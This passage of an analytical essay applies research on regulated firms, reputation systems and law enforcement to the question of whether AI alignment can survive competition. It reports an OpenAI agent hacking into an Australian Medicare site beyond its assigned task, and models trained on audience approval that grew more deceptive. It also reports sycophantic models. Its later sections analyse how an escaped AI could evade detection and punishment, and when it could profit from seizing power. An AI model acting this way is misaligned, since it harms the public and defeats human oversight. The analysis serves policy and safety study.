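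A difference in the testing rules for older and newer cars provides more direct evidence. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer shortly before the test, but this also resets several indicators that take time to recover. The rules allowed two unrecovered indicators on cars from 2000 or earlier and only one on newer cars, so the trick was easier on older cars. Competition raised pass rates for older cars and had almost no effect on newer ones. Legitimate repairs would be unlikely to produce such a sharp difference between cars built a year apart.

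A new garage with no competitors nearby was stricter than an established one, but each competitor raised a new garage's pass rate about four times as much as an established garage's. Three-quarters of new garages closed within two years, so most had little to lose in the long run and badly needed customers. Bennett and colleagues do not show whether lenient new garages lasted longer, or whether strict ones closed because they were strict.

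Strict garages were less common where there was competition, but they did not disappear. Among garages without a nearby competitor, 10.9% were in the strictest tenth of all garages, compared with 9.1% of those with at least one. The state was also policing garages to some extent. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109, so about 1.5% of garages lost their license at least temporarily. This enforcement did not stop the cheating, though the cheating might have been much worse without it.

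Prices in this market are fixed and customers dislike the standard, the conditions under which Dewatripont and Tirole expect competition to do the most damage. The result should not be applied to markets where firms can cut prices instead.

### Making auditors independent in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed auditors' incentives. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. An auditor who reported the truth risked losing the factory's business to a more lenient rival, much like an honest garage in New York.

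Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results in 2013. They worked with the regulator and 473 factories, and randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system. In this group, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate. The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

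Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent inspectors measuring the same kind of emissions found that 59% did. Most of the false reports put the factory just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories responded by cutting their pollution, and the largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

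The standard recovered once auditors stopped losing customers for being honest. The government had to be able to punish factories, because an honest report would have had little effect if nobody acted on it. But the recovery did not require better values from the auditors or stricter limits from the government.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. They also measured pollution rather than profits, so we can't tell whether the cleaner factories lost business to competitors that still chose their own auditors. A later experiment by the same researchers suggests that more policing does not always help. They arranged for the regulator to inspect some factories about twice as often, but this did little to reduce average pollution, partly because the regulator had already been concentrating on the worst offenders.

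### A promise without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. American chemical companies responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of conduct on pollution and safety that every member of the main trade association had to sign. But for years no outsider checked whether companies complied, and the association did not expel those that didn't.

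Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the code in a 2000 study, using government records of toxic releases from chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They compared each plant's releases with what they would expect from its size and type of business. Companies that joined were already dirtier than others in the same line of business. After joining, they improved no faster than companies outside the program, and some evidence suggests they improved more slowly.

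In a later study, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with similar plants owned by other companies and found that membership raised toxic air pollution by about 16%.

The code was weak because a member could benefit from it without spending anything. The public tended to judge the chemical industry as a whole, as it judged carmakers after Volkswagen's scandal, so each company gained from other members' cleaner plants. A company could also point to its membership when critics complained, which may be why dirtier companies were keen to join.

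Neither study can show that honest members lost business to dishonest ones, or what the same companies would have done without the code. They may have joined because they expected their pollution to be hard to reduce, and King and Lenox could only partly allow for that. The records also cover only toxic releases, not the code's other goals, such as accident prevention. But the studies do give a reason to distrust a standard that companies can claim to follow without anyone checking, because the standard mostly failed while the companies kept their membership and their customers.

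### American companies and foreign bribes

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. For the next two decades, most of their foreign competitors faced no such law at home. Germany and France even let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income. American companies of that period are therefore a good example of ethical firms with unconstrained rivals.

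Economists disagree about how much American companies lost after the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 banned them from bribing foreign officials. James Hines found in 1995 that American business activity had fallen in countries where bribery was common after the law passed. Two years later, Shang-Jin Wei found that American investors avoided corrupt countries no more than investors from other rich countries did. More recently, Stefan Zeume found that after Britain passed a strict bribery law in 2010, British companies with business in very corrupt countries lost stock market value and their sales there grew more slowly. These results suggest that companies can lose some business by refusing to pay bribes, but none of the studies shows a general collapse, and large companies could expand elsewhere.

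In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening new foreign-bribery investigations for 180 days, with some exceptions, and to review existing ones. He argued that excessive enforcement made American companies less competitive by keeping them from doing what their foreign rivals commonly did. In June the department resumed enforcement under narrower guidelines. Prosecutors were to concentrate on serious bribery, especially cases that involved criminal cartels, threatened national security or cost an identifiable American company business.

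The argument is weaker than it would have been in 1980. Nearly all rich countries have since banned foreign bribery, although many rarely enforce the ban. American prosecutors can also charge foreign companies that sell shares in the United States or pay bribes through it. Siemens, a German company, agreed to pay American authorities $800 million in 2008, and most of the largest penalties since then have fallen on foreign companies. A general pause meant to help American companies compete therefore also helps some of their foreign rivals. The June guidelines partly address this by giving priority to cases in which bribes hurt American companies.

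Nobody can yet tell whether companies began to pay more bribes, because bribery cases usually come to light years later. The expected penalty has probably fallen, but not to zero. The law remains in force, and prosecutors generally have at least five years to bring charges, so a bribe paid in 2025 could lead to a prosecution under the next president. Britain, France and Switzerland also announced in March 2025 that they would work together more closely against bribery.

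A government that worries about unpunished rivals can either punish them or free its own companies from the standard. Rich countries chose the first course in 1997, when they signed a convention against foreign bribery. The United States chose the second when it paused enforcement of its own ban. The pause may help American companies survive, but only by making it easier for them to give up the standard.

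### Which firms closed and which changed their conduct

| Case | What happened to compliant firms | What happened to the standard |
|---|---|---|
| California cannabis | Many growers closed, but licensed businesses kept over a third of the market | Mostly survived within the licensed market |
| Informal firms | Registered firms survived and tend to take over as countries grow | Partly slipped, through hiring off the books |
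| New York emissions tests | No clear evidence that strict garages closed | Slipped where garages had more competitors |
| Responsible Care | Members stayed in business | Members did no better than other companies |
| Gujarat audits | Not measured | Failed when factories chose their auditors, and recovered when they did not |
| Foreign bribery | Some lost business in corrupt countries | Survived under enforcement, but the government relaxed it in 2025 |

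California is the only case with good evidence that compliant firms closed, and even there illegal competition was only one of the causes. Licensed growers had thin margins and high taxes, and a state tracking system made it hard for them to stop complying unnoticed. Some sold part of their crop illegally anyway. Growers with the cheapest product suffered most, because small differences in cost mattered more to them.

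Garages, auditors and chemical companies could cope with unpunished rivals more easily because they could secretly lower their own standards. A garage that passes dirty cars looks like an honest one from the outside. When a firm can hide what it is doing, competition is more likely to change its conduct than to put it out of business. American companies abroad could pay bribes secretly, but prosecutors sometimes found out, so many gave up some business instead.

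Registered firms in poorer countries did best because they were far more productive than most of their informal rivals, and because the two groups often served different customers. In the cannabis market, only licensed businesses could open legal shops and sell tested products. In both cases, these advantages helped compliant firms cover the cost of meeting the standard.

Alignment is more like the emissions test than a cannabis tax, because customers can't easily tell whether a company has done it properly. If AI companies behave like the garages, careful companies under pressure are more likely to become a little less careful each year than to go bankrupt. The number still in business would then be poor evidence of whether their standards had survived.

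## Whether customers and reputation can replace the state

Drivers in New York rewarded garages for breaking the emissions rules, but traders in some other markets have kept one another honest with little help from a government. If customers and trading partners could do the same for AI, good conduct might survive where courts and regulators cannot enforce it.

### Merchants and diamond dealers

In the eleventh century, a group of Jewish merchants known as the Maghribi traders did business across the Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Egypt could save himself a voyage by sending goods to an agent in Sicily. But the agent could sell them, report a lower price and keep the difference. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that the traders solved this problem by forming a coalition whose members hired only one another as agents and refused to hire anyone who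 had cheated a fellow member. Members could also cheat a known cheat without damaging their own reputations.

Boycotts are often fragile, since someone who has not been cheated may be willing to hire the offender. Greif's model explains why a merchant would avoid him out of self-interest. An agent with a clean record who cheats loses his job and his chance of working for any other merchant in the group. A known cheat has already lost those other chances, so he risks only his current job and needs higher pay to stay honest, which makes him more expensive to hire than an agent with a clean record.

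The evidence comes mainly from letters that a synagogue in Old Cairo stored for centuries. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) describes the case of Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem. When a rumor spread that he had embezzled another trader's money, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped working with him. He later cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network. The boycott worked over a long distance without a court, but it may have punished an innocent man.

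Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, reply that none of Greif's examples proves that a coalition existed. The traders signed formal partnerships and took disputes to Jewish courts and sometimes to Muslim authorities, who might send soldiers to make a debtor pay. Greif answered that the scholarship they cited contained only four disputes about agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. He agreed that courts helped in other ways, such as by registering agreements and making misconduct public. In the published version of their article, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some traders belonged to a network of trusted associates who helped enforce agreements informally. Both sides therefore think the traders used reputation and courts together, but they disagree about how much each contributed. Because the traders used both, the case can't show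 whether reputation alone would have been enough.

Diamond dealers built a more formal system. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) describes the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which then had 2,000 members. Members had to take disputes with one another to the club's arbitrators instead of a court. If a dealer lost and did not pay within ten working days, the club put his photograph on the wall and notified diamond exchanges around the world. It could also suspend or expel him. Dealers had a strong reason to pay promptly, because doing so could keep the dispute secret.

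The state still played a part. New York courts upheld the arbitration agreement and would enforce the club's decisions, although dealers rarely asked them to. The club preferred to suspend dealers rather than expel them, because a suspended dealer still had a reason to cooperate, while an expelled one had nothing left to lose and might sue.

Reputation was little use against cheating that nobody could detect. A broker might receive an offer of $500 a carat, tell the seller it was $400 and keep the difference. To prevent this, the buyer wrote his offer on a sealed envelope containing the stone and signed across the seal.

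### Ratings on illegal drug markets

Online drug markets are a better test of reputation without the state, because no court will enforce a drug deal. The sites look much like Amazon. Buyers rate sellers, and a site often holds the buyer's money until the drugs arrive. Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017) concluded in *Order without Law* that an orderly market can emerge even among anonymous traders with doubtful intentions.

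*Dealing with Uncertainty* (Eschenbaum and Liebert, 2021) estimates the value of a good rating. In March 2015 one of the two largest drug sites suddenly closed, and many of its sellers moved to the other, where they had to start again without ratings. Their prices fell by up to 9% on average and took about three months to recover. The average seller lost about $4,800 in revenue. Eschenbaum and Liebert calculate that an established seller of good quality earned $1,650 a week more than he would have with a newcomer's rating.

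Those losses also roughly indicate how much ratings can deter cheating. A cheating seller can return under a new name, so a bad rating won't stop him if he earns more from cheating than it costs to rebuild a reputation. Eschenbaum and Liebert expect exclusion to cost sellers more in markets where they can't hide who they are.

The site closed because its administrators stole about $34 million that buyers and sellers had left in their accounts. The administrators had been the enforcers, since they ran the ratings and held the payments. Their victims had no court to turn to and could only take their business elsewhere.

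*Signalling strategies and opportunistic behaviour* (Andrei and Veltri, 2025) looked for signs of fraud on another site, AlphaBay. Fraud was less common among sellers who had good reviews and a long history, and who let the site hold the payment. It was more common among those who wrote long, cheerful product descriptions with a varied vocabulary. These are correlations, and dishonest sellers may have shorter histories because they leave sooner. But anybody can write a cheerful description, or now have a language model write thousands, whereas a good record takes time to build.

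Reputation doesn't always raise prices. *The Risk Creates the Reward* (Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie, 2025) cites a review of research on online markets in which about 41% of studies found that a good reputation had no effect on price or a negative one. The paper's own analysis of 10,465 drug sales found that reputation mattered more for non-prescription drugs, whose contents buyers have more reason to worry about. So buyers pay for honesty when it protects them. Their ratings needn't reflect harm to anyone else, so a seller who delivers pure heroin on time can earn excellent ratings even if the drug harms his customers' families.

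### Whether AI markets meet the same conditions

Private enforcement worked best when traders had lasting identities and much to lose from exclusion, news of cheating spread, and victims could tell they had been cheated.

| Condition | Maghribi traders | Diamond dealers | Online drug sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | Traders knew one another by name | Club membership, with a photograph | An account the seller can abandon |
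| Information that travels | Letters between merchants | Notices at exchanges worldwide | Public ratings |
| Exclusion that hurts | Loss of work and partners | Loss of supplies and contacts | Lower prices for about three months |
| Victims who can judge | Imperfectly, since sales took place far away | Usually, because dealers are experts | Partly, after delivery |

AI companies meet the first three conditions fairly well. They have valuable brands, journalists report their failures, and customers can move to a competitor. They have more trouble with the fourth, because customers can see whether a model's code runs but not whether the model is aligned.

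Identity is also a problem for AI agents that trade on their own. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes ERC-8004, a technical standard for checking an agent's identity and past behavior. A record of past behavior is useful only if an agent can't easily abandon a bad one. A drug seller needed about three months to rebuild his rating, but a developer could replace an agent that has a bad record with a copy under a new name almost immediately. A good record can also mislead buyers if the developer has since put a different model behind the same name.

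A dealer from out of town could trade at the diamond club only if a member took full financial responsibility for him. If every AI agent similarly needed a person or company to guarantee its debts, its victims could seek compensation from somebody with money and a lasting identity. An AI that had escaped its developer's control would have no guarantor, so cautious traders could refuse to deal with it. But collecting from an unwilling guarantor might require a court.

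Customers may also leave the buying to AI agents, which so far have been poor judges of quality. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, agents acting for customers tended to accept the first offer. Replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, far larger than any other effect the researchers measured. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. A careful business that needed longer to reply would have lost nearly all of those customers.

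*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) adds that a seller can learn which wording persuades AI buyers without knowing that it exploits a bias. Human customers make different mistakes from one another, so some may notice a trick and warn the others. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a trick that works on one will probably work on all.

Better agents could make customers more effective enforcers. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) points out that agents can compare far more products than a person can, and they could presumably read safety reports that most people would ignore. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites a study in which AI shopping assistants increased retailers' sales and reduced returns, which suggests that customers got more of what they wanted. Developers may also have corrected some of the biases in the 2025 models. But even a perfect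 shopping agent can consider only the information that sellers and inspectors provide, and it will protect strangers only if its owner wants it to.

### Models trained to win over an audience

El and Zou's experiment also shows what can happen when approval is the only reward. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to please simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each message. In one form of the training, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

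In the summary on the website of the machine learning conference ICML, El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behavior.

The two numbers in each pair are not directly comparable. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3%" means the trained model won 56.3% of its contests with the original. The increases in harm are relative to starting rates that were often very low. The two sales figures also come from different forms of training, and the election figures come from different models. All the figures in the table come from the form of training that included the audience's comments.

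| Task and model | Contests won against the original | False messages before training | False messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

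Llama's sales pitches were misleading in only about three more cases per thousand. GPT-4o judged the pitches, and when people checked 100 of its judgments across all the tasks, they agreed with 88. That agreement is good but leaves room for doubt about such a small change. The increase in Qwen's false social media posts is about ten times as large and much harder to dismiss.

Training the models on what an audience likes did not always make them both more successful and less honest. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more successful, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate.

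The simulated customers never received the product, so they couldn't leave a bad review or refuse to buy again. The experiment therefore left out most of what kept the merchants and diamond dealers honest. It gives good reason to doubt that an audience's approval is enough to keep a model truthful, but it can't show how well real customers could do that through reviews and repeat purchases. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might know a claim is false and penalize it. They repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and other demographic details, and most kinds of harmful behavior again became more common, although GPT-4o-mini simulated that audience too.

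OpenAI acted as a private enforcer when its system rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task. A supplier can police its customers this way as long as they need its servers, but it has no such control over Qwen and Llama, which anyone can download and train.

### Users who prefer flattery

Experiments with people suggest that customers sometimes reward the wrong behavior. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

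In one of the experiments that followed, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more candid one. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. They rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The flattering model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

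Each participant talked to only one of the models, so nobody knowingly chose flattery over candor. A single conversation also can't show whether people would change their minds after bad advice had ended a friendship. But developers use people's immediate reactions to train models, so those reactions matter even if users later regret them. The other person in the quarrel, who may never get an apology, cannot rate the model. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce flattery and that outside regulation or another form of accountability may be necessary.

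Flattery is a problem for the idea that customers will pay for alignment, because users can see what a flattering model does and they like it. Better information about the model might help some users, but telling people that the advice came from an AI did not significantly weaken its effect on their judgment.

### Anthropic's commercial success

The best evidence on the other side is Anthropic, which presents itself as focused on safety. The state penalized it for keeping a standard, and it prospered anyway. When the Trump administration wanted it to remove guardrails from its AI, Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk. By the time it filed to go public in June 2026, it had overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI startup and was worth nearly $1 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

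Anthropic's customers are mostly businesses, which may care more about reliability than people chatting for advice do. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* reports that businesses account for 80% of the company's business. In April 2026, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the number of business customers, according to spending data cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). This is strong evidence that a company can spend money on safety and still win customers.

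We cannot tell from this whether those customers were paying for safety, because Anthropic's models were also very capable. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, cited their lead in coding when it assessed Anthropic's strength. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 69.2% of the problems on one programming test, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Suppose a business thinks this lead is worth $30 a month for each programmer, and Claude costs $20 more than its rival. The business will buy Claude whether it values Anthropic's safety work at $10 a month, values it at nothing, or regards the safeguards as a $5 nuisance.

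Anthropic's advertising suggests that some customers regard safeguards as a nuisance. Before its stock market listing, the company promoted new models that were less likely to trigger them, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and some users would see about 60% fewer related to cybersecurity. The models may have been just as safe, since Anthropic could have reduced false alarms while still blocking as many dangerous requests. But a company that expected customers to pay for caution would have less reason to advertise that its safeguards intervened less often.

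Price matters to these customers too. One chief executive told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" and that some open models were just as good. If he is right, Anthropic can pass the cost of safety on to customers only while its models are better in ways they notice.

We could test whether customers value safety itself by comparing sales of two equally capable models at the same price, one with much better evidence of safety. We could also look at a company's sales after it weakened its safety policy without changing its product. Anthropic has changed its safety policy, but its models have also kept improving, so its later sales can't settle the question. Its market value is even harder to interpret, because it reflects what investors expect the company to earn from all its products.

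### Harm that customers cannot punish

Some customers care about strangers. In Bartling, Weber and Yao's experiment, some buyers paid extra for the responsible product. But those buyers knew which product was harmful, and they could avoid the harm by spending a little more.

The incentive is weaker when a harmful product is very profitable. In Thanassoulis's model, a manager who faces no penalty cheats as much as he can when the gain outweighs his guilt. A business might buy an AI marketing tool that harms the public for the same reason. A political campaign might choose a model because it is good at misleading voters, and the voters could not respond by switching to a competitor because they are not the customers.

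An unaligned AI might not need customers. It could steal money or computing power, or persuade officials to give it more authority. The threat of losing future sales would not restrain it, because it would have none to lose. It might also sell useful services honestly for years and use the profits for something its customers would have opposed. Their ratings would accurately describe the services but give no warning of how the profits would be used.

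Suppliers have more power over AIs than customers do, because every AI needs chips and electricity. The owners of data centers could refuse to serve an AI that had no guarantor, much as the diamond club turned away strangers. But an AI that broke into a data center could run without the owner's permission until the owner discovered it and shut down the computers it was using.

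## Whether an unaligned AI could be caught and punished

A fine deters a factory from dumping waste because an inspector can find the waste, trace it to the factory's owner and take money the owner wants to keep. An AI that had broken into a data center might have no owner to trace and no money to take. Punishment works under five conditions, which are easy to overlook because companies usually meet them.

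1. Somebody detects the offense. New York's lenient garages were hard to tell from honest ones.
2. The enforcer can trace it to an offender with a lasting identity. A drug seller with terrible ratings can open a new account.
3. The offender has something to lose. New garages had little, and they gave in to competition more readily.
4. The penalty is larger than the gain. California's illegal cannabis growers probably lose less to enforcement than they save in taxes.
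5. The enforcer is stronger than the offender and does not depend on it. A customs officer who bought his post to collect bribes will not report the importers who pay them.

The expected penalty for an offense is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of punishment. That chance depends on whether the enforcer can detect the offense, trace it to the offender and collect the penalty. If an enforcer detects half of all offenses, traces half of those and collects from half of the offenders it traces, it punishes one offense in eight. More inspectors would increase detection, but they would make no difference if the enforcer could never trace an offense to anyone.

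### Offenders with too little to lose

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, studied people and firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause. A firm with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that makes it liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes it liable for $30,000, since it loses everything either way.

In Shavell's model, the firm chooses how much care to take. Care costs *x* and leaves a chance *h*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *L*. Society is best off when *x* + *h*(*x*)*L* is as small as possible. But a firm whose assets *A* are smaller than *L* minimizes

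*x* + *h*(*x*)*A*,

because *A* is the most it can lose. The poorer the firm, the less care it takes, and below a certain level of assets it takes none.

Suppose the owner of the $30,000 firm could spend $4,000 worth of her time on safety checks, which would lower the chance of a $100,000 accident from 15% to 5%. The checks would prevent $10,000 of expected harm, so she ought to do them. But her own expected loss would fall by only $3,000, from $4,500 to $1,500, so she skips them.

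The problem is smaller if courts make a firm pay only when it has been careless. The checks would then free the owner from liability and save her the full $4,500, which is more than the $4,000 of her time they take. But if the firm had only $20,000, carelessness would cost her just $3,000 on average, and she would skip the checks again.

Large companies can also be judgment-proof, meaning that they have too little to lose for a fine to deter them. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. An AI company worth a trillion dollars would be in the same position if one of its models could start a pandemic.

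*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, proposes separating offenders who can't pay from offenders nobody can catch. Economists used to treat them as the same problem, but the distinction affects the remedy. Suppose again that the harm is $100,000. A rich firm that courts catch 30% of the time has an expected penalty of $30,000, and so does a firm that courts always catch but that owns only $30,000. A court can correct the first case by raising the penalty to about $333,000, but that would have no effect on the poorer firm. An AI without an owner would probably be both hard to catch and unable to pay.

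Taking back what the offender gained helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose that whoever catches an offender takes the gain, *G*, and everything else it owns, *A*. If the chance of this is *p*, the offender can expect (1 − *p*)*G* − *pA* from the crime, which stops being profitable when *p* reaches

*G*/(*G* + *A*).

A 10% chance of discovery is enough to deter an offender with $9 million to lose from trying to gain $1 million. If the offender has only $1 million to lose, the chance must be 50%. If it has nothing to lose, it will try unless discovery is certain.

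Shavell suggests criminal penalties for people who have too few assets for monetary penalties to deter them, since they can still lose their freedom. The closest equivalents for an AI are deletion and retraining. Either could deter an AI that wanted to go on pursuing its goals, but the threat of deleting one copy would be a weak deterrent if other copies with the same goals kept running.

### Four kinds of offender

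| Condition | Company | AI agent run by a company | AI without an owner | AI or group of AIs able to resist the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Often, through inspectors, victims or staff | Often through the company's own records | From its effects or its use of computers | Possible, but perhaps too late |
| Lasting identity | Registered name, owners and address | The company's | None, and copies can use new names | Possible, but of little use |
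| Something to lose | Money, licenses and managers' freedom | The company's assets | Computing power and any money it has obtained | A great deal, if anybody could take it |
| Penalty larger than the gain | Usually, up to the value of its assets | Usually, for the company | Only if discovery is very likely | No, if success brings control |
| Stronger, independent enforcer | Usually | Usually, though it may need the company's information | Yes, while the AI is weak | No |

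Lessons from ethical firms carry over fairly well to an AI agent that a company runs, because the state can punish the company and leave it to deal with the agent. The law already treats employers this way when their workers cause harm. According to Shavell, making a second party liable reduces risk to the extent that this party has assets at stake and can control the offender. AI companies have the assets, but alignment researchers worry that they may not be able to control their agents. If they can't, a fine can only make them more reluctant to use agents they don't understand.

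Those lessons stop applying when an AI escapes its developer's control. Police could still seize the computers it runs on, but there would be no company to fine and no manager with a reason to be more careful next time. If the AI or a group of AIs became strong enough to resist seizure, the state could not enforce any penalty.

### The Medicare breach

Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) presents a timeline of emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament, which show how long news of the breach took to spread.

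The internal agent, which lacked the safeguards that public models usually have, was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then broke into the Medicare site and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by August 12, after searching through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 they emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency noticed the email about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

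The email came 83 days after the breach, and OpenAI had known for at least 29 of them. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), judged both the timing and the method of the disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures suited deliberate attacks by people. Officials were unsure how new this kind of incident was, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy.

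Detection therefore depended on the company that the state might want to punish. PM&C accepts that AI developers know more than anyone else about how their models behave, and recommends that the government consider requiring developers to report incidents by a deadline.

A rule that requires companies to report breaches needs its own penalty for concealment. Suppose a company pays $10 million if it reports a breach and has a 20% chance of being caught if it stays silent. Reporting is cheaper on average only if the fine for a concealed breach is above $50 million. If the government doubled the fine for a reported breach to $20 million but left the fine for concealment at $50 million, companies would have a reason to hide more breaches.

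### Whom Australia plans to punish

After the breach became public, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). In November he called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. He gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Several Australian AI experts had wanted a prosecution. In December, Information Age listed a government taskforce, the official review and plans for legislation in 2027 among the consequences, but no charge or fine.

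ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) describes the planned regulator as a response to the breach. It could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies that break mandatory safety and security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider criminal law changes. One option is a "failure to prevent" offense for companies that did not take reasonable steps to stop their model from doing something harmful that it then did.

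That offense would remove a possible defense, since prosecutors might struggle to prove that anybody at OpenAI intended a break-in. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The offense also resembles the rule under which Shavell's firm pays only if it was careless, so it might influence a company even when the possible harm is larger than its assets. Its effect would depend largely on what courts consider reasonable, which is hard to define while nobody knows how to make an agent reliably safe.

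All these measures would apply to companies, and none would punish an agent. That makes sense for an agent like OpenAI's, since its developer can retrain it or stop using it. The measures would affect an escaped AI only indirectly, by giving its developer a stronger reason to prevent the escape.

Australia is also a fairly weak enforcer, because OpenAI is an American company. PM&C recommends encouraging AI companies to set up research and training in Australia to give the government more influence over them, since the state could threaten a company's operations there. But Australia would also lose jobs and expertise if the company left, and the same review expects the government to rely on close cooperation with AI companies. The state may therefore depend on the company it needs to punish, even when that company is an ordinary one.

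### Attackers who use open models and resold access

OpenAI could trace the Medicare breach because the agent was its own and it had kept records of the agent's actions. Investigators have less evidence in other attacks. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI. It said the attackers' costs had fallen largely because hacking software was easy to obtain and they could combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets a customer's software use a company's model, and a reseller sells that access to others.

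Open models and resold access both make attribution harder. An attacker can run an open model on his own computer, so its developer has no record of what he does. If he buys access from a reseller, the developer's records may lead only to the reseller or to an account in a false name. Police can still follow payments or seize the reseller's records, which may identify him. The NCSC's findings concern the speed, scale and cost of attacks, so they are only indirect evidence of how often investigators can identify the attacker.

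The attackers in these cases are people, and police who find them can arrest them. An AI without an owner could attack in the same ways, and investigators might spend months looking for a human attacker who did not exist. They might also blame the wrong person, since an AI could act through a stolen account.

Defense can partly make up for weak attribution. The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. An organization can repair these without knowing who might attack it, and the repairs protect it equally from criminals, a company's misbehaving agent and an AI that nobody runs. But they do not punish anyone, so an attacker who fails can try again somewhere else.

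### When success removes the enforcer

An enforcer usually has years to solve a crime. If tax inspectors have a 10% chance each year of discovering a fraud, they have about a 52% chance of discovering it within seven years, and they can still punish the company as effectively then as in the first year. But if an AI needs only one month to take control of the government, inspectors with the same annual chance of discovery have less than a 1% chance of discovering the attempt in time. If they discover it afterward, the AI will already control the government, and nobody will be able to punish it.

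By that standard, the Medicare breach took a long time to come to light. The 83-day delay made little difference to Australia's ability to fine OpenAI, but it would have been disastrous if the agent had been using the time to seize power.

The size of the penalty matters less too, because the state can impose it only if the attempt fails. Let *s* be the chance of success, *G* what the AI would gain by succeeding and *A* what it would lose by failing. The attempt is worthwhile for the AI if

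*s* > *A*/(*G* + *A*).

If the AI has 10 to lose and 990 to gain, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 1%. A fine of a million wouldn't change this, since the AI has only 10. To raise the threshold to 50%, the state would need to be able to take 990 from it, as much as it could gain.

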